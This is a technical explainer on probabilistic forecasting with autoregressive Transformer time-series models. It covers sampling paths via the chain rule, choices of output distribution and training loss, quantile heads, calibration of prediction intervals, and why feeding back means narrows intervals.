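# Probabilistic forecasting with autoregressive Transformers: sample paths, prediction intervals and calibration

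## What a probabilistic forecast is and how a decoder-only Transformer makes one

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales or a city's hourly demand for electricity. A point forecast gives one number for each future time. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution, so someone ordering stock or scheduling power plants can see how far the outcome may differ from the best guess. Statisticians have long made both kinds with models such as ARIMA, which they usually fit to one series at a time. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large pretrained Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They train one network, called a time series foundation model, on many series and then apply it to new ones, often without further training (zero-shot forecasting).

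Most chatbots run on a decoder-only Transformer, which predicts a probability distribution for the next word. Software draws a word from that distribution, appends it to the input, and repeats the process. The same loop can forecast a time series, with numbers in place of words. Running it over the whole forecast period produces one simulated future, called a sample path. The spread of many sample paths shows how uncertain the forecast is.

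### A week of bread sales

For example, a bakery might use a year of daily sales to forecast the coming week's. The context is the 365 past values the model receives. The horizon is the seven days ahead, and "step h" is the h-th of those days.

Suppose the model's forecast for tomorrow's sales is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 loaves and a standard deviation of 20. A quantile is the value below which the outcome should fall with a given probability; here the 0.1 quantile is 74 loaves and the 0.9 quantile is 126. The range between them is an 80% prediction interval, where 80% is the nominal level. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals over many forecasts. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and it doesn't depend on the outcomes. A baker who used the whole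 year's distribution of sales as each day's forecast might be well calibrated, but would learn little about tomorrow.

The distribution for a single day is a marginal distribution, and the distribution for all seven days together is the joint distribution. The difference matters when the baker has to buy flour for the week. Suppose every day has the same bell curve as tomorrow. If the days vary independently, good days offset bad ones, and the 80% interval for the week's total runs from 632 to 768 loaves. If all seven days rise and fall together, it runs from 521 to 879. The seven daily forecasts are identical in both cases, so the baker cannot tell from them which interval is right. Peak load and the day on which stock runs out also depend on the joint distribution. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with solar power. It completes one set of marginal quantiles into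 paths in two ways, with independent time steps and with steps that move in lockstep, and then compares each day's maximum output.

### The chain rule

A decoder-only model never outputs the joint distribution as such. It outputs one conditional distribution at a time, and a standard identity of probability, the chain rule, ties these together:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x₇ | past) = p(x₁ | past) × p(x₂ | past, x₁) × … × p(x₇ | past, x₁, …, x₆)

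Here x₁ to x₇ are the seven days' sales and "past" is the context. For a horizon of H steps, the product has H factors, each a forecast of one step given everything before it.

Because of this identity, sampling one step at a time draws from the model's joint distribution. We draw x₁ from the first factor, put that value into the second factor, draw x₂, and so on. The probability (or density) of a path is the product of the factors along it, which is the left-hand side of the identity. For example, suppose each day is either busy or quiet, tomorrow is busy with probability 0.5, and the model gives an 80% chance that the day after is the same as tomorrow. Sampling step by step then produces two busy days in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of runs. The marginal probability of a busy second day is 50%, so drawing each day separately from its marginal would produce two busy days in only 25% of runs.

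Sampling introduces no approximation beyond the finite number of paths. Any other error in the joint distribution comes from the one-step conditional distributions the network learned. Forecasters draw paths because the marginal distribution for day seven is an average over every possible course of the previous six days, and a one-step model has no formula for that average. The seventh values from many sample paths provide an estimate of that distribution.

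### Tokens, patches and causal attention

A Transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each represented as a list of numbers. *Lag-Llama* (Rasul, Ashok and colleagues, 2023) makes one token per time step. Each token holds values from chosen earlier dates and calendar features such as the hour and the day. Most later models instead cut the series into patches, which are blocks of consecutive steps that each become one token. With patches of 32 steps, the bakery's year takes 12 tokens instead of 365, with the last only partly full.

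Attention layers then update each token's representation with a weighted combination of information from the tokens, using weights that the network computes from their content. Causal attention limits this combination to the token itself and earlier ones. The representation at a given day therefore depends only on that day and earlier ones, and the output head, the network's last layer, can turn it into a forecast of what follows.

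This restriction makes training more efficient. As Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timestral*, a single pass over a fully observed series yields a forecast from every position, each based only on that position's past. When attention runs in both directions, later observations leak into earlier representations, so training on a different starting point generally means encoding the context again.

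When a model uses patches, the product in the chain rule runs over patches, and each factor is a joint distribution over a block of steps. If the head outputs a separate distribution for each step, the model doesn't specify how steps within a block depend on each other, and the samples capture only the dependence between blocks. The output block can also be longer than the input patch. Earlier versions of TimesFM, Google's forecaster, take in 32 time points per token and output 128, according to Google Research's *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*. A model's single-pass length is the number of future steps it predicts in one forward pass. With a single-pass length of 128, a 300-step forecast takes three passes.

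### Three designs that the evidence mixes

Much of the empirical evidence on sampled forecasts comes from models that are not decoder-only. Chronos-T5, which Amazon released in 2024, is an encoder-decoder. It sorts values into a fixed vocabulary of bins. Its encoder processes the context with attention in both directions, and its decoder generates the future one bin at a time. The decoder takes each sampled bin as input for the next step, so the chain-rule argument applies unchanged.

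Moirai 1.x, from Salesforce, is a masked encoder. It places blank tokens at the future positions and predicts a distribution for all of them at once. It does not feed sampled values back into the input, so the value sampled for Tuesday does not depend on the value sampled for Monday in the same run. Moirai 2.0 switched to a decoder-only network with quantile outputs.

Labels in the literature are a poor guide to how a model makes its forecasts. *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) classifies Chronos as decoder-only, and Petralia and colleagues call Timestral "causal encoder-only". A more useful test is whether the model takes its own drawn values back as input. The attention pattern alone may matter less than the names suggest. Yao, Yang and colleagues trained plain encoder-only and decoder-only Transformers on the same 17 billion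 time points, at sizes up to about 100 million parameters. The two improved with scale at similar rates, measured by negative log-likelihood (minus the log of the probability or density that a model gave to the value that occurred). The encoder-only models did slightly better on data like the training set. These results measure how well the models assign probabilities, but they don't show what happens to prediction intervals when a model runs for hundreds of steps on its own draws.

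### From sampling to single-pass quantiles

The sampling loop predates its use in Transformers. DeepAR, which David Salinas and colleagues developed at Amazon in the late 2010s, ran it on a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. Lag-Llama (2023) is the clear decoder-only example. Rasul and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of the language model LLaMA on 7,965 series to predict the parameters of a heavy-tailed, bell-shaped distribution for the next value. They simulated many trajectories and took uncertainty intervals from them. Chronos and TimesFM followed in 2024, and Datadog's first Toto model, a decoder-only sampler for data from computer systems, came soon after.

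Sampling takes a lot of computation. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) reproduced Toto's published scores to within 0.02% by taking the median of 256 samples per forecast. With a single point forecast per series they missed by 5.5%, which they attribute mainly to the sample count. Models that need repeated calls also fall further behind in speed as the horizon grows, as the timings in *FlexCast* (2026) show for Chronos, Sundial and TimeMoE. Petralia and colleagues also warn that a model that takes its own predictions as input can compound its errors.

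Public benchmarks gave developers another reason to move away from sampling. They mostly score point forecasts and marginal distributions, and Yao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread of quantile models to this. A model that outputs a few quantiles for every step in one pass is fast and does well on these benchmarks.

Contiguous patch masking, a training method introduced with the recurrent model TiRex in 2025, made this practical for causal models. It hides runs of consecutive patches during training, so the network learns to forecast several patches ahead without seeing the ones in between. At forecast time, a block of hidden patches stands in for the horizon, and the network produces the whole forecast at once. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 both adopted the method in 2026. TimesFM-3 is still decoder-only, but it forecasts in a single forward pass, whereas its predecessors forecast patch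 by patch (Google Research, *TimesFM-3*). It returns nine quantiles per step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile (*Foundation or Formula?*, 2026), so the widest interval a user can take directly from its output is an 80% one. Timestral outputs 21 quantiles, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, for up to 1,024 steps in one pass.

### The leading models in late 2026

The strongest single pretrained forecasters at the end of 2026 include Timestral (Mistral), TimesFM-3 (Google), Chronos-2 (Amazon) and Toto 2.0 (Datadog). All four output marginal quantiles, not sample paths. The main exception near the top is PathFM, which turns random noise into a path for a whole block of future steps at once. Sundial and the original Toto also produce paths, but they score lower.

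The ranking of the leading models is less certain than the announcements suggest. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) ranks the company's largest model first among pretrained zero-shot models on the three main public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. Sikder and Pillutla found it 11th, 3rd and 4th on the full leaderboards in November, which also include other kinds of entry, and they could not statistically distinguish it from its neighbours on any of the three. In their September snapshot, all top ten places on GIFT-Eval were held by agentic pipelines, which select or combine several forecasters for each series.

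### What an interval means, and whether it holds

Anyone who plans to rely on these forecasts needs to know what a model's intervals mean and whether they contain the outcome at their nominal rate.

Petralia and colleagues treat a foundation model as an approximation to Bayesian inference, with the training data as the prior. The ideal forecast averages over all the processes that could have produced the context, weighted by how plausible the training data make each one. On this view, the bakery's 80% interval is a claim about how similar series tended to continue in the training data. If that data held too much unpredictable variation, the intervals will be too wide even for a regular series, and if it held too little, the model will be overconfident. Nothing guarantees that the interval will be reliable for a shop whose customers behave unlike anything in the training data. The interval's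 meaning also depends on whether it covers a single day or the week's total, and marginal quantiles supply only daily intervals.

We can check a prediction interval by counting how often the actual values fall inside it. *Introducing t0-beta* (The Forecasting Company, 2026) reports a test in which an outside firm, Macrocosm, used the company's model to forecast hourly electricity prices in four Texas zones from January 2024 to May 2026, making each forecast the morning before. The nominal 80% interval contained 75% of the prices. The company names extreme price spikes as the remaining difficulty. The hours with these spikes matter most to a trader, but a single coverage figure averages them with all the quiet hours.

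## Choosing an output distribution and training it by negative log-likelihood

The output head turns the Transformer's representation of the past, a list of several hundred numbers, into a probability distribution for the next value. The head is usually a linear layer followed by simple functions that keep its outputs valid, for example by making a standard deviation positive or a set of probabilities add up to one. The head limits which shapes the distribution can take, and training determines which of those shapes the model predicts for each context.

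### Gaussian and Student-t heads

The simplest head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a Gaussian (normal) density:

p(x) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

The linear layer can return any number a, but σ must be positive. A common way to ensure this is softplus, log(1 + eᵃ), which is near zero when a is very negative and close to a when a is large. A Gaussian is symmetric with one peak, and its tails are so thin that an outcome more than six standard deviations from the mean should occur about once in 500 million draws. Sales, prices and server loads jump that far much more often.

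The Student-t distribution has heavier tails, which a third parameter controls:

p(x) = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (Γ(ν/2) √(πν) τ) × (1 + ((x − μ)/τ)² / ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

Here μ is the location, τ the scale and ν the degrees of freedom. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers and is used here only to make the density integrate to one. As ν grows, the density approaches a Gaussian. With ν = 3, about 0.9% of draws fall more than six scale units from the centre.

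The standard deviation of the Student-t is τ√(ν/(ν − 2)), not the scale τ itself, and it is finite only when ν is above 2. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) therefore compute ν as 2 plus a softplus in *This Time is Different*, the paper on Datadog's original Toto. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) impose the same lower bound in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, the paper on Moirai 1.x. The bound rules out the heaviest tails. Rasul and colleagues gave Lag-Llama a plain Student-t head to keep the model simple, and left more flexible distributions for later work.

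For the bakery, a Student-t with location 100, scale 20 and ν = 3 allows for a festival day with 220 loaves sold. But the curve is symmetric, so it also assigns a 0.8% probability to negative sales.

### Counts, skewed data and mixtures

The negative binomial distribution covers only the whole numbers from zero upward:

P(x) = Γ(x + r) / (Γ(x + 1) Γ(r)) × (1 − p)^r × p^x

Softplus keeps r positive, and a sigmoid function keeps p between 0 and 1. The mean is rp/(1 − p), and the variance is the mean divided by (1 − p). For example, a forecast of 100 loaves with a standard deviation of 20 requires p = 0.75 and r ≈ 33. Because the variance always exceeds the mean, no values of r and p can fit a machine that makes almost exactly 100 parts every hour.

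Forecasters usually rescale a series before modelling it, and rescaled counts are no longer whole numbers. Woo and colleagues therefore evaluate the same formula at fractional x for Moirai, and they give the density only up to a constant of proportionality. This constant depends on r and p, so a training loss that left it out would not be an exact negative log-likelihood. With r = 1 and p = 0.5, for example, the area under the curve is 0.72 instead of 1.

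The log-normal distribution suits positive quantities with a long right tail, such as incomes or river flows. It models the logarithm of the value as Gaussian, so it cannot produce a zero.

A model that must forecast many kinds of series can combine several distributions in a mixture:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + w_K p_K(x)

A softmax exponentiates the raw outputs and divides each result by their total, so the mixture weights are positive and add up to one. To sample, we pick a component at random according to the weights and draw from it. Moirai 1.x mixes a Student-t, a negative binomial, a log-normal and a Gaussian. The Gaussian has a standard deviation fixed at 0.001 and is for values the model can predict almost exactly. *Moirai-MoE* (2024) trains a decoder-only successor to predict such a mixture for the next token.

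Toto models each time step with a mixture of 24 Student-t distributions. A mixture can have several peaks, which suits data from a shop that is either open or closed, and with enough components it can approximate almost any density. Cohen and colleagues switched to Student-t components for Toto because Gaussian ones made training numerically unstable on data with extreme outliers.

Maximum likelihood has a known problem with mixtures. If one component is centred on a single training value and its scale shrinks towards zero, the density at that value grows without limit. The training likelihood therefore keeps improving even as the forecast becomes useless.

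### Scaling a series and undoing it

One series may count ten loaves a day and another ten million web requests. Models therefore work with scaled values z = (x − m)/s, where m and s come from the context, and the head describes the distribution of z. In the original units, the density and its negative logarithm are:

p(x) = (1/s) × p_z((x − m)/s)

−log p(x) = −log p_z(z) + log s

The term log s affects reported scores but not training, because it does not depend on the network's weights. If the baker counts in dozens instead of loaves, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the same forecast drops by log 12, about 2.5. The NLL of a continuous variable can be negative, and two models' NLLs are comparable only if they are computed in the same units.

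A sample z is converted back to the original units by x = m + sz. For a Gaussian or Student-t, this changes the location from μ to m + sμ and multiplies the scale by s. Distributions with a lower bound need more care because the bound shifts too. If m is the context mean, a log-normal that starts at z = 0 starts at that mean in the original units, so it no longer covers positive values below the mean.

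Woo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Limits of Pre-training for Time Series Forecasting*, set m and s to the mean and standard deviation of the context. Rasul and colleagues found that the median and interquartile range, which outliers affect less, worked well for Lag-Llama. Both teams also give the network information about the scale as an extra input, because the scaled series no longer shows whether the shop sells ten loaves or ten thousand.

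When a model trains on every position at once, computing m and s from the whole training series gives each position information about its own future. Toto therefore computes the mean and standard deviation for each patch using only values up to the end of that patch. To keep training stable on series with extreme changes, its developers still clip the standard deviation using statistics of the full series, and accept the small leak of future information this causes.

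### Bins instead of a formula

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) keeps the output layer of a language model almost unchanged. It divides each series by s, the mean absolute value of the context, and sorts the results into 4,094 evenly spaced bins between −15 and 15. The head outputs a score for every bin, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To forecast, Chronos draws a bin from these probabilities and multiplies the bin's centre by s. The scaling subtracts nothing, so a value of zero, such as a day with no sales, stays at zero.

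Bin probabilities can represent a distribution of any shape, including one with several peaks, but only within a fixed range and at a fixed resolution. For the bakery, with s = 100, each bin is 0.73 loaves wide and the range ends at 1,500 loaves, which is ample. For a series that stays near 10,000 and moves by 20 a day, each bin is 73 units wide, so all the movement may fall into one bin. For rare events, the range can be too small. If a shop sells one piano every 20 days, s is 0.05 and the largest value the bins can represent is 0.75, so the model cannot forecast a sale. In Ansari and colleagues' tests on artificial series, Chronos followed straight-line trends but forecast exponential growth poorly.

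The training loss for bins does not depend on the distance between them. If the true value falls in bin 2,000, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is on bin 2,001 or bin 5. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. Ansari and colleagues found that it largely does, since its predicted distributions covered contiguous ranges of bins. More bins slightly improved the accuracy of the median forecast, but the probabilistic score first improved and then got worse. Ansari and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects how the score weights large series, and they note that very fine bins each contain few training values.

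### The training objective

Taking the negative logarithm of the chain rule turns its product into a sum:

−log p_θ(x₁, …, x_T) = −log p_θ(x₁) − log p_θ(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p_θ(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here θ denotes the network's weights. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average of these terms over many windows of many series. At every position the input consists of the true past values rather than the model's own predictions, which is known as teacher forcing. With causal attention, one pass through the network gives every term in the sum except those too early to have a useful context.

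For a Gaussian head, each term is

log σ + (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2π)

Narrowing the forecast lowers the first term and raises the second. Over many outcomes, the σ² that minimizes the average loss is the mean squared error around μ, so the model must estimate its typical error to achieve a low loss. For a binned head, the loss for each observation is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct bin, which language-model developers call cross-entropy.

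### Why the minimum is the true one-step distribution

Consider one context c. Let p(x | c) be the true distribution of the next value and q(x | c) the model's forecast. The average loss over the values that can follow is

E[−log q] = −∫ p log q dx = −∫ p log p dx + ∫ p log(p/q) dx = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is the average loss when the forecast is the true distribution p. It measures how unpredictable the data are, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra average loss from using q in place of p. For binned heads, sums replace the integrals.

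The KL divergence is never negative. To see why, we can use the fact that log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = q/p gives

−KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p log(q/p) dx ≤ ∫ p (q/p − 1) dx ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The divergence is zero only when q equals p, so the average loss in a given context is lowest when the forecast is the true conditional distribution. The loss averaged over contexts is therefore lowest when this holds in every context that occurs in the data.

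For example, suppose each day is either busy or quiet and has an 80% chance of being the same type as the day before, but a model assigns this a 60% chance. The model's average loss is 0.592, using natural logarithms. The entropy is 0.500, so further training could remove the remaining 0.092.

The "true" distribution here is that of the training data as a whole. Petralia and colleagues base their Bayesian interpretation of foundation models on this idea.

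### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the head can represent the true distribution. Suppose that scaled bread sales really follow a Student-t with location 0, scale 1 and ν = 3, but we give the model a Gaussian head. This table shows the loss for single outcomes:

| Distance from the centre | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Gaussian, σ = 1.73 | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
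| 2 | 2.92 | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 2.97 | 3.77 |
| 6 | 18.92 | 7.47 | 6.13 |

A festival day six units from μ has a negative log-likelihood of 18.9 under the unit Gaussian and 6.1 under the Student-t, because the Gaussian loss grows with the square of the distance and the Student-t loss only with its logarithm. The gradient that moves μ towards the outlier is also about ten times as large under the unit Gaussian, so one unusual day can disturb training.

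A Gaussian head can reduce the loss from outliers only by widening the whole curve. Its average loss is lowest when its variance matches that of the data, which is ν/(ν − 2) = 3, so training leads to σ = √3 ≈ 1.73. The average loss is then 1.97, while the entropy of the data distribution is 1.77. The difference of 0.2 is a KL divergence that more data or training cannot remove while the head stays Gaussian.

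The fitted Gaussian's intervals are too wide at some levels and too narrow at others. Its 80% interval extends 2.22 units to each side, where 1.64 would be enough, and covers about 89% of outcomes. Its 99% interval extends 4.46 units, where 5.84 are necessary, and covers about 98%, so it misses twice as often as it should. The 95% interval covers about 96%, so a baker who checked only that level would conclude that the model was well calibrated.

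Training minimises the average loss over a finite set of windows, so a large network can also overfit by learning noise specific to those windows. In their 2023 experiments on server data, Woo and colleagues found that validation results worsened as training went on for their two smaller datasets. A mixture component that collapses onto a single value is an extreme case of overfitting.

The guarantee also covers only contexts like those in the training data, not new kinds of series. It applies to predicting one step from the true past, but during sampling the model receives its own draws as input. The section "Why intervals become too narrow in long autoregressive forecasts" examines this mismatch. When a head outputs a separate distribution for each step in a patch, as Toto's does for 64 steps at a time, any dependence between those steps also leaves a KL divergence that training cannot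 remove.

### Quantile heads and the pinball loss

The quantile heads of most recent models avoid the choice of a distribution family altogether. Developers train each quantile on the pinball loss. For a quantile level α, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

α × (y − q) if y is at or above q

(1 − α) × (q − y) if y is below q

With α = 0.9 and a forecast of 126 loaves, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if customers want 136 and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if they want 116. A baker who loses nine times as much on each missing loaf as on each leftover one faces this loss, and should bake the 0.9 quantile of demand.

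To find the best forecast for a given context, let F(q) be the true probability that the outcome is at most q. Raising q by a tiny amount adds (1 − α) per unit whenever the outcome is below q, and saves α per unit whenever it is above. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

(1 − α) F(q) − α (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − α

This is negative when q is too low and positive when it is too high, so the minimum is at the α-quantile, where F(q) = α. A quantile head trained on the pinball loss therefore also targets the true conditional distribution, at the levels it outputs. In the Student-t example, a quantile head with enough data would give the correct 80% interval of ±1.64, while the Gaussian gives ±2.22.

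The pinball loss grows linearly with the error, so outliers have limited influence. Returning to original units multiplies the pinball loss by s but only adds log s to the NLL. A model trained on pinball loss in raw units would therefore learn mostly from the series with the largest values.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score for probabilistic forecasts, is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels between 0 and 1, and lower is better. Benchmarks approximate it with nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Training a quantile head on those levels therefore optimises the benchmark score almost directly.

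A head that outputs only quantiles can produce quantiles that cross, with the 0.8 quantile above the 0.9 one, unless its design prevents this. Finite data and unfamiliar series still limit its forecasts. It also provides no full distribution from which to draw the next value, a problem covered in "Forecasting many steps from models that output only quantiles".

### Comparisons of heads, 2023 to 2025

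Several teams have run ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model and keep the rest. In those described here, the teams scored forecasts by accuracy, CRPS or NLL and did not report how often prediction intervals contained the outcome. The section "How well calibrated current models are" describes an experiment that measured this.

In 2023 Woo and colleagues compared heads on data from the cloud computing systems of Microsoft (Azure), Google (Borg) and Alibaba. They pretrained a masked encoder on each dataset and forecast 48 five-minute steps on machines or tasks that they had held out. The alternatives to the Student-t included four quantile heads and two normalizing flows, which are networks that bend a simple distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. For Azure the score is CRPS, and for the other two it is the CRPS of the sum of two measurements:

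| Head | Azure | Borg | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t | 0.093 | 0.115 | 0.016 |
| Quantile heads (range of four) | 0.117–0.124 | 0.113–0.119 | 0.016–0.017 |
| Normalizing flows (range of two) | – | 0.157–0.180 | 0.077–0.081 |

The team concluded that the Student-t was a simple and robust choice. Its advantage over quantile heads comes only from Azure. On Borg, the gap between the Student-t and each quantile head was smaller than 0.009, the amount by which repeated runs of an earlier baseline varied. The flows performed badly, which the team attributes to difficult optimisation. This supports Rasul and colleagues' reason for avoiding flows in Lag-Llama.

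A year later the same group found a single Student-t too restrictive for a model meant to cover all domains. When Woo and colleagues replaced the mixture in the smallest Moirai model with a Student-t, its error on the Monash datasets, relative to a naive forecast, rose from 0.655 to 0.740. That score measures only point forecasts. For intervals, the paper gives one example, from hourly road traffic, in which the symmetric Student-t produced unsuitable intervals around the daily peaks.

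In the 2025 Toto ablation, Cohen and colleagues measured NLL on held-out data from Datadog's monitoring of its own systems. They trained each version for 75,000 steps, a little over half the length of the full run, and used the same held-out data to choose its best checkpoint. Replacing the mixture with a single Student-t raised NLL by 27.2%. Replacing the running scale with one computed from the whole series raised it by 27.3%, so scaling mattered about as much as the choice of distribution. A change of units shifts NLL by a constant and so changes these percentages. They show which components matter most for Toto, but are a poor guide to how much the intervals would improve.

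Toto's loss has a second part, which its developers added to keep the mixture from collapsing. It gives NLL a weight of 0.57, and the remaining 0.43 goes to a Cauchy loss on the error of the mixture's mean x̂:

log(1 + ½((x − x̂)/δ)²), with δ = 0.1

Like the Student-t loss, the Cauchy loss grows slowly for large errors. Adding it weakens the guarantee in theory, because for a skewed distribution the value of x̂ that minimises the Cauchy loss is generally not the true mean. But training on NLL alone gave an 11.1% worse NLL than training with both terms. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the extra term stabilises training. The proof identifies the best possible forecast but does not show that training will reach it.

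*Fourier Head* (Gillman, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether binned heads improve when they are designed to give neighbouring bins similar probabilities. The team pretrained Chronos with a head that outputs the coefficients of a smooth curve, a sum of up to 550 sine and cosine frequencies, and reads the bin probabilities off that curve. On 20 datasets that the model had not seen, the scaled error of the median forecast fell from 0.883 to 0.852, though part of this gain came from a second change, narrower bins where the data are dense. The bin probabilities became about six times smoother by the team's own measure, but the weighted quantile loss, which approximates CRPS, barely changed, from 0.750 to 0.749. Jagged probabilities therefore seem to have done almost no harm to the original Chronos's probabilistic accuracy.

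Forecasting models later shifted toward quantile heads, although these had done no better than the Student-t in the 2023 comparison. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts 16 models and model families by how they represent uncertainty, and eight of them output quantiles directly. Four use a parametric density (Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.x, Moirai-MoE and Toto 1.0), Chronos-T5 and TabPFN-TS use bins, and Sundial and TimeDiT generate whole paths from noise.

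## Generating sample paths one step at a time

The output head describes only the next value or the next patch, so a longer forecast from such a model needs the sampling loop.

### The algorithm

For a model that predicts one step at a time, a horizon of H steps and N sample paths, the procedure is:

1. Compute the location m and the scale s from the context, and convert every past value to z = (x − m)/s.
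2. Run the network on the scaled values and take the output distribution at the last position.
3. Draw one value at random from that distribution.
4. Append the drawn value to the input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the path has H new values.
6. Convert the path back to the original units with x = m + sz.
7. Go back to the scaled context and repeat steps 2 to 6 with new random numbers until there are N paths.

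Step 3 depends on the head. For a Gaussian, the software multiplies a standard normal random number by σ and adds μ. For bins, it picks a uniform random number u between 0 and 1, adds up the bin probabilities from the lowest bin until the total exceeds u, and chooses the last bin it added. Chronos feeds that bin's index straight back into the decoder and converts bins to values only when the path is complete.

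The values of m and s stay fixed along the path. Rasul and colleagues convert every sampled step of a Lag-Llama forecast back to the original scale with the statistics of the original context. If the software recomputed m and s after each draw, a path that drifted upward would change the scaled value of every past observation.

In Lag-Llama, step 4 adds more than one number, because each token also holds calendar features and values from earlier dates. The calendar features are known in advance, but some of the earlier values may be sampled. For daily data, the value from seven days before is observed for the first seven days of the forecast and sampled from the eighth day onward.

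Rasul and colleagues call their procedure "greedy autoregressive decoding", which is misleading. For language models, greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next token, which would produce the same path on every run. Lag-Llama draws its values at random, so it produces many different paths.

### A process with a known answer

We can check what the loop does on a process simple enough to solve by hand:

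x_t = 0.9 x_{t−1} + ε_t

Each value is 90% of the previous one plus independent noise ε, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a first-order autoregressive process. Suppose the last observed value is 2 and a network has learned the process perfectly.

The first output distribution has mean 1.8 and variance 1. If the first path draws 2.3, its second distribution has mean 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.07 and variance 1. If a second path draws 0.8, its second distribution has mean 0.72. Every output distribution has variance 1, but the means differ from path to path, which adds to the spread of the sampled values.

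To see how much it adds, we can write the second value in terms of the last observation x₀:

x₂ = 0.9 x₁ + ε₂ = 0.81 x₀ + 0.9 ε₁ + ε₂

Since x₀ is known, the variance comes only from the noise terms, and is 0.81 + 1 = 1.81. At step h it is

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81^(h−1) = (1 − 0.81^h) / 0.19

This gives 2.47 at step 3 and 4.62 at step 10. The variance levels off at 5.26, the variance of the series itself, because the last observation eventually carries no information about the future.

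Sampling reproduces this growth in variance without using the formula. Each path carries its own ε₁ into step 2, its own ε₁ and ε₂ into step 3, and so on. With enough paths (the next section covers how many), the variance of the values at step 10 is close to 4.62. The paths also keep the dependence between steps, including the correlation of 0.67 between steps 1 and 2.

The calculation assumes that the ε terms are independent, and so does the loop when it uses new random numbers for each draw. *Better Batch for Deep Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Zheng, Choi and Sun, 2024) shows that real errors can violate this assumption. Zheng and colleagues plotted DeepAR's one-step errors on two hourly series and found that each error was correlated with the one before. In the example above, a correlation of 0.3 between ε₁ and ε₂ would add 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.54 to the variance at step 2, which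 independent draws would miss. The chain rule still holds when errors are correlated, but the correlation means that the network has left some predictable structure in its context unused. Zheng and colleagues therefore learn the correlations between neighbouring errors during training and adjust each forecast for the errors just observed. They report better accuracy for both DeepAR and a Transformer.

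A real network has to infer the coefficient 0.9 from the context. Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos-T5 series from autoregressive processes in which each value depends on the previous one to four values. They judged its sampled forecasts and intervals plausible for all of these processes. On the two simplest, a classical autoregressive model fitted to the series had a smaller squared error than Chronos. On the more complex processes, Chronos did about as well as a fitted model of the correct order. They did not report how often the intervals contained the outcome in this comparison.

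Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) did make such a count in *Beyond Accuracy*, using one simulated series with the same coefficient of 0.9 and smaller noise. They tested five pretrained models on forecasts of 64 steps. For each quantile level from 0.1 to 0.9, they compared the level with the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile. The average gap ranged from 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points across the models. These models output quantiles for many steps at once, so the test shows that a network can learn the growth in variance directly, without a sampling loop.

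### Feeding back the mean or the median

Appending the mean of each output distribution instead of a random draw requires computing only one path, but it gives the wrong prediction intervals. For the process above, the means are exactly right (1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and so on). However, the network treats each appended mean as an observation, so every output distribution has variance 1, no matter how far ahead it is.

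| Step | True forecast variance | Variance with mean feedback | Coverage of the nominal 90% interval with mean feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 2.47 | 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 4.62 | 1 | 56% |

The shortcut also discards the dependence between steps. Treating the ten distributions as independent would give a nominal 90% interval for the ten-step total that covers about 29% of outcomes.

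Adler and colleagues report that the versions they tested of TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt, the faster successor to Chronos-T5, both extend their forecasts with the mean or median. These models forecast a whole block of steps per pass, so the error is concentrated at the start of each block after the first. Suppose a perfect model with a single-pass length of 64 forecasts our process. Its forecast variance rises correctly to 5.26 at step 64, then drops back to 1 at step 65, where the second block starts. The nominal 90% interval covers about 53% of outcomes at step 65 and 88% by step 74. The error could be worse in a real network, since a block of 64 smooth mean values may look like the start of a calm period.

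For many series, feeding back the mean or median also makes the centre of the forecast wrong. Suppose a pump draws either 0 or 100 kilowatts and has an 80% chance of staying in its current state each hour. If it is running now, the mean for the next hour is 80 kilowatts, so feeding back the mean gives the network a reading the pump never produces. Feeding back the median would append 100 kilowatts every hour, and the forecast would show a pump that never switches off. Random draws avoid both problems, because each path contains only values that are possible under the model, and the pump switches off at different times in different paths.

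### How much computation the paths take

A one-step model needs about N × H forward passes to sample N paths of H steps. By default, Chronos samples 20 paths of 64 steps, which takes 1,280 passes for one series, so a retailer with 10,000 products would need 12.8 million. Point feedback is appealing because it forecasts each step only once. When Adler and colleagues experimented with sampled trajectories, they drew 100 per forecast.

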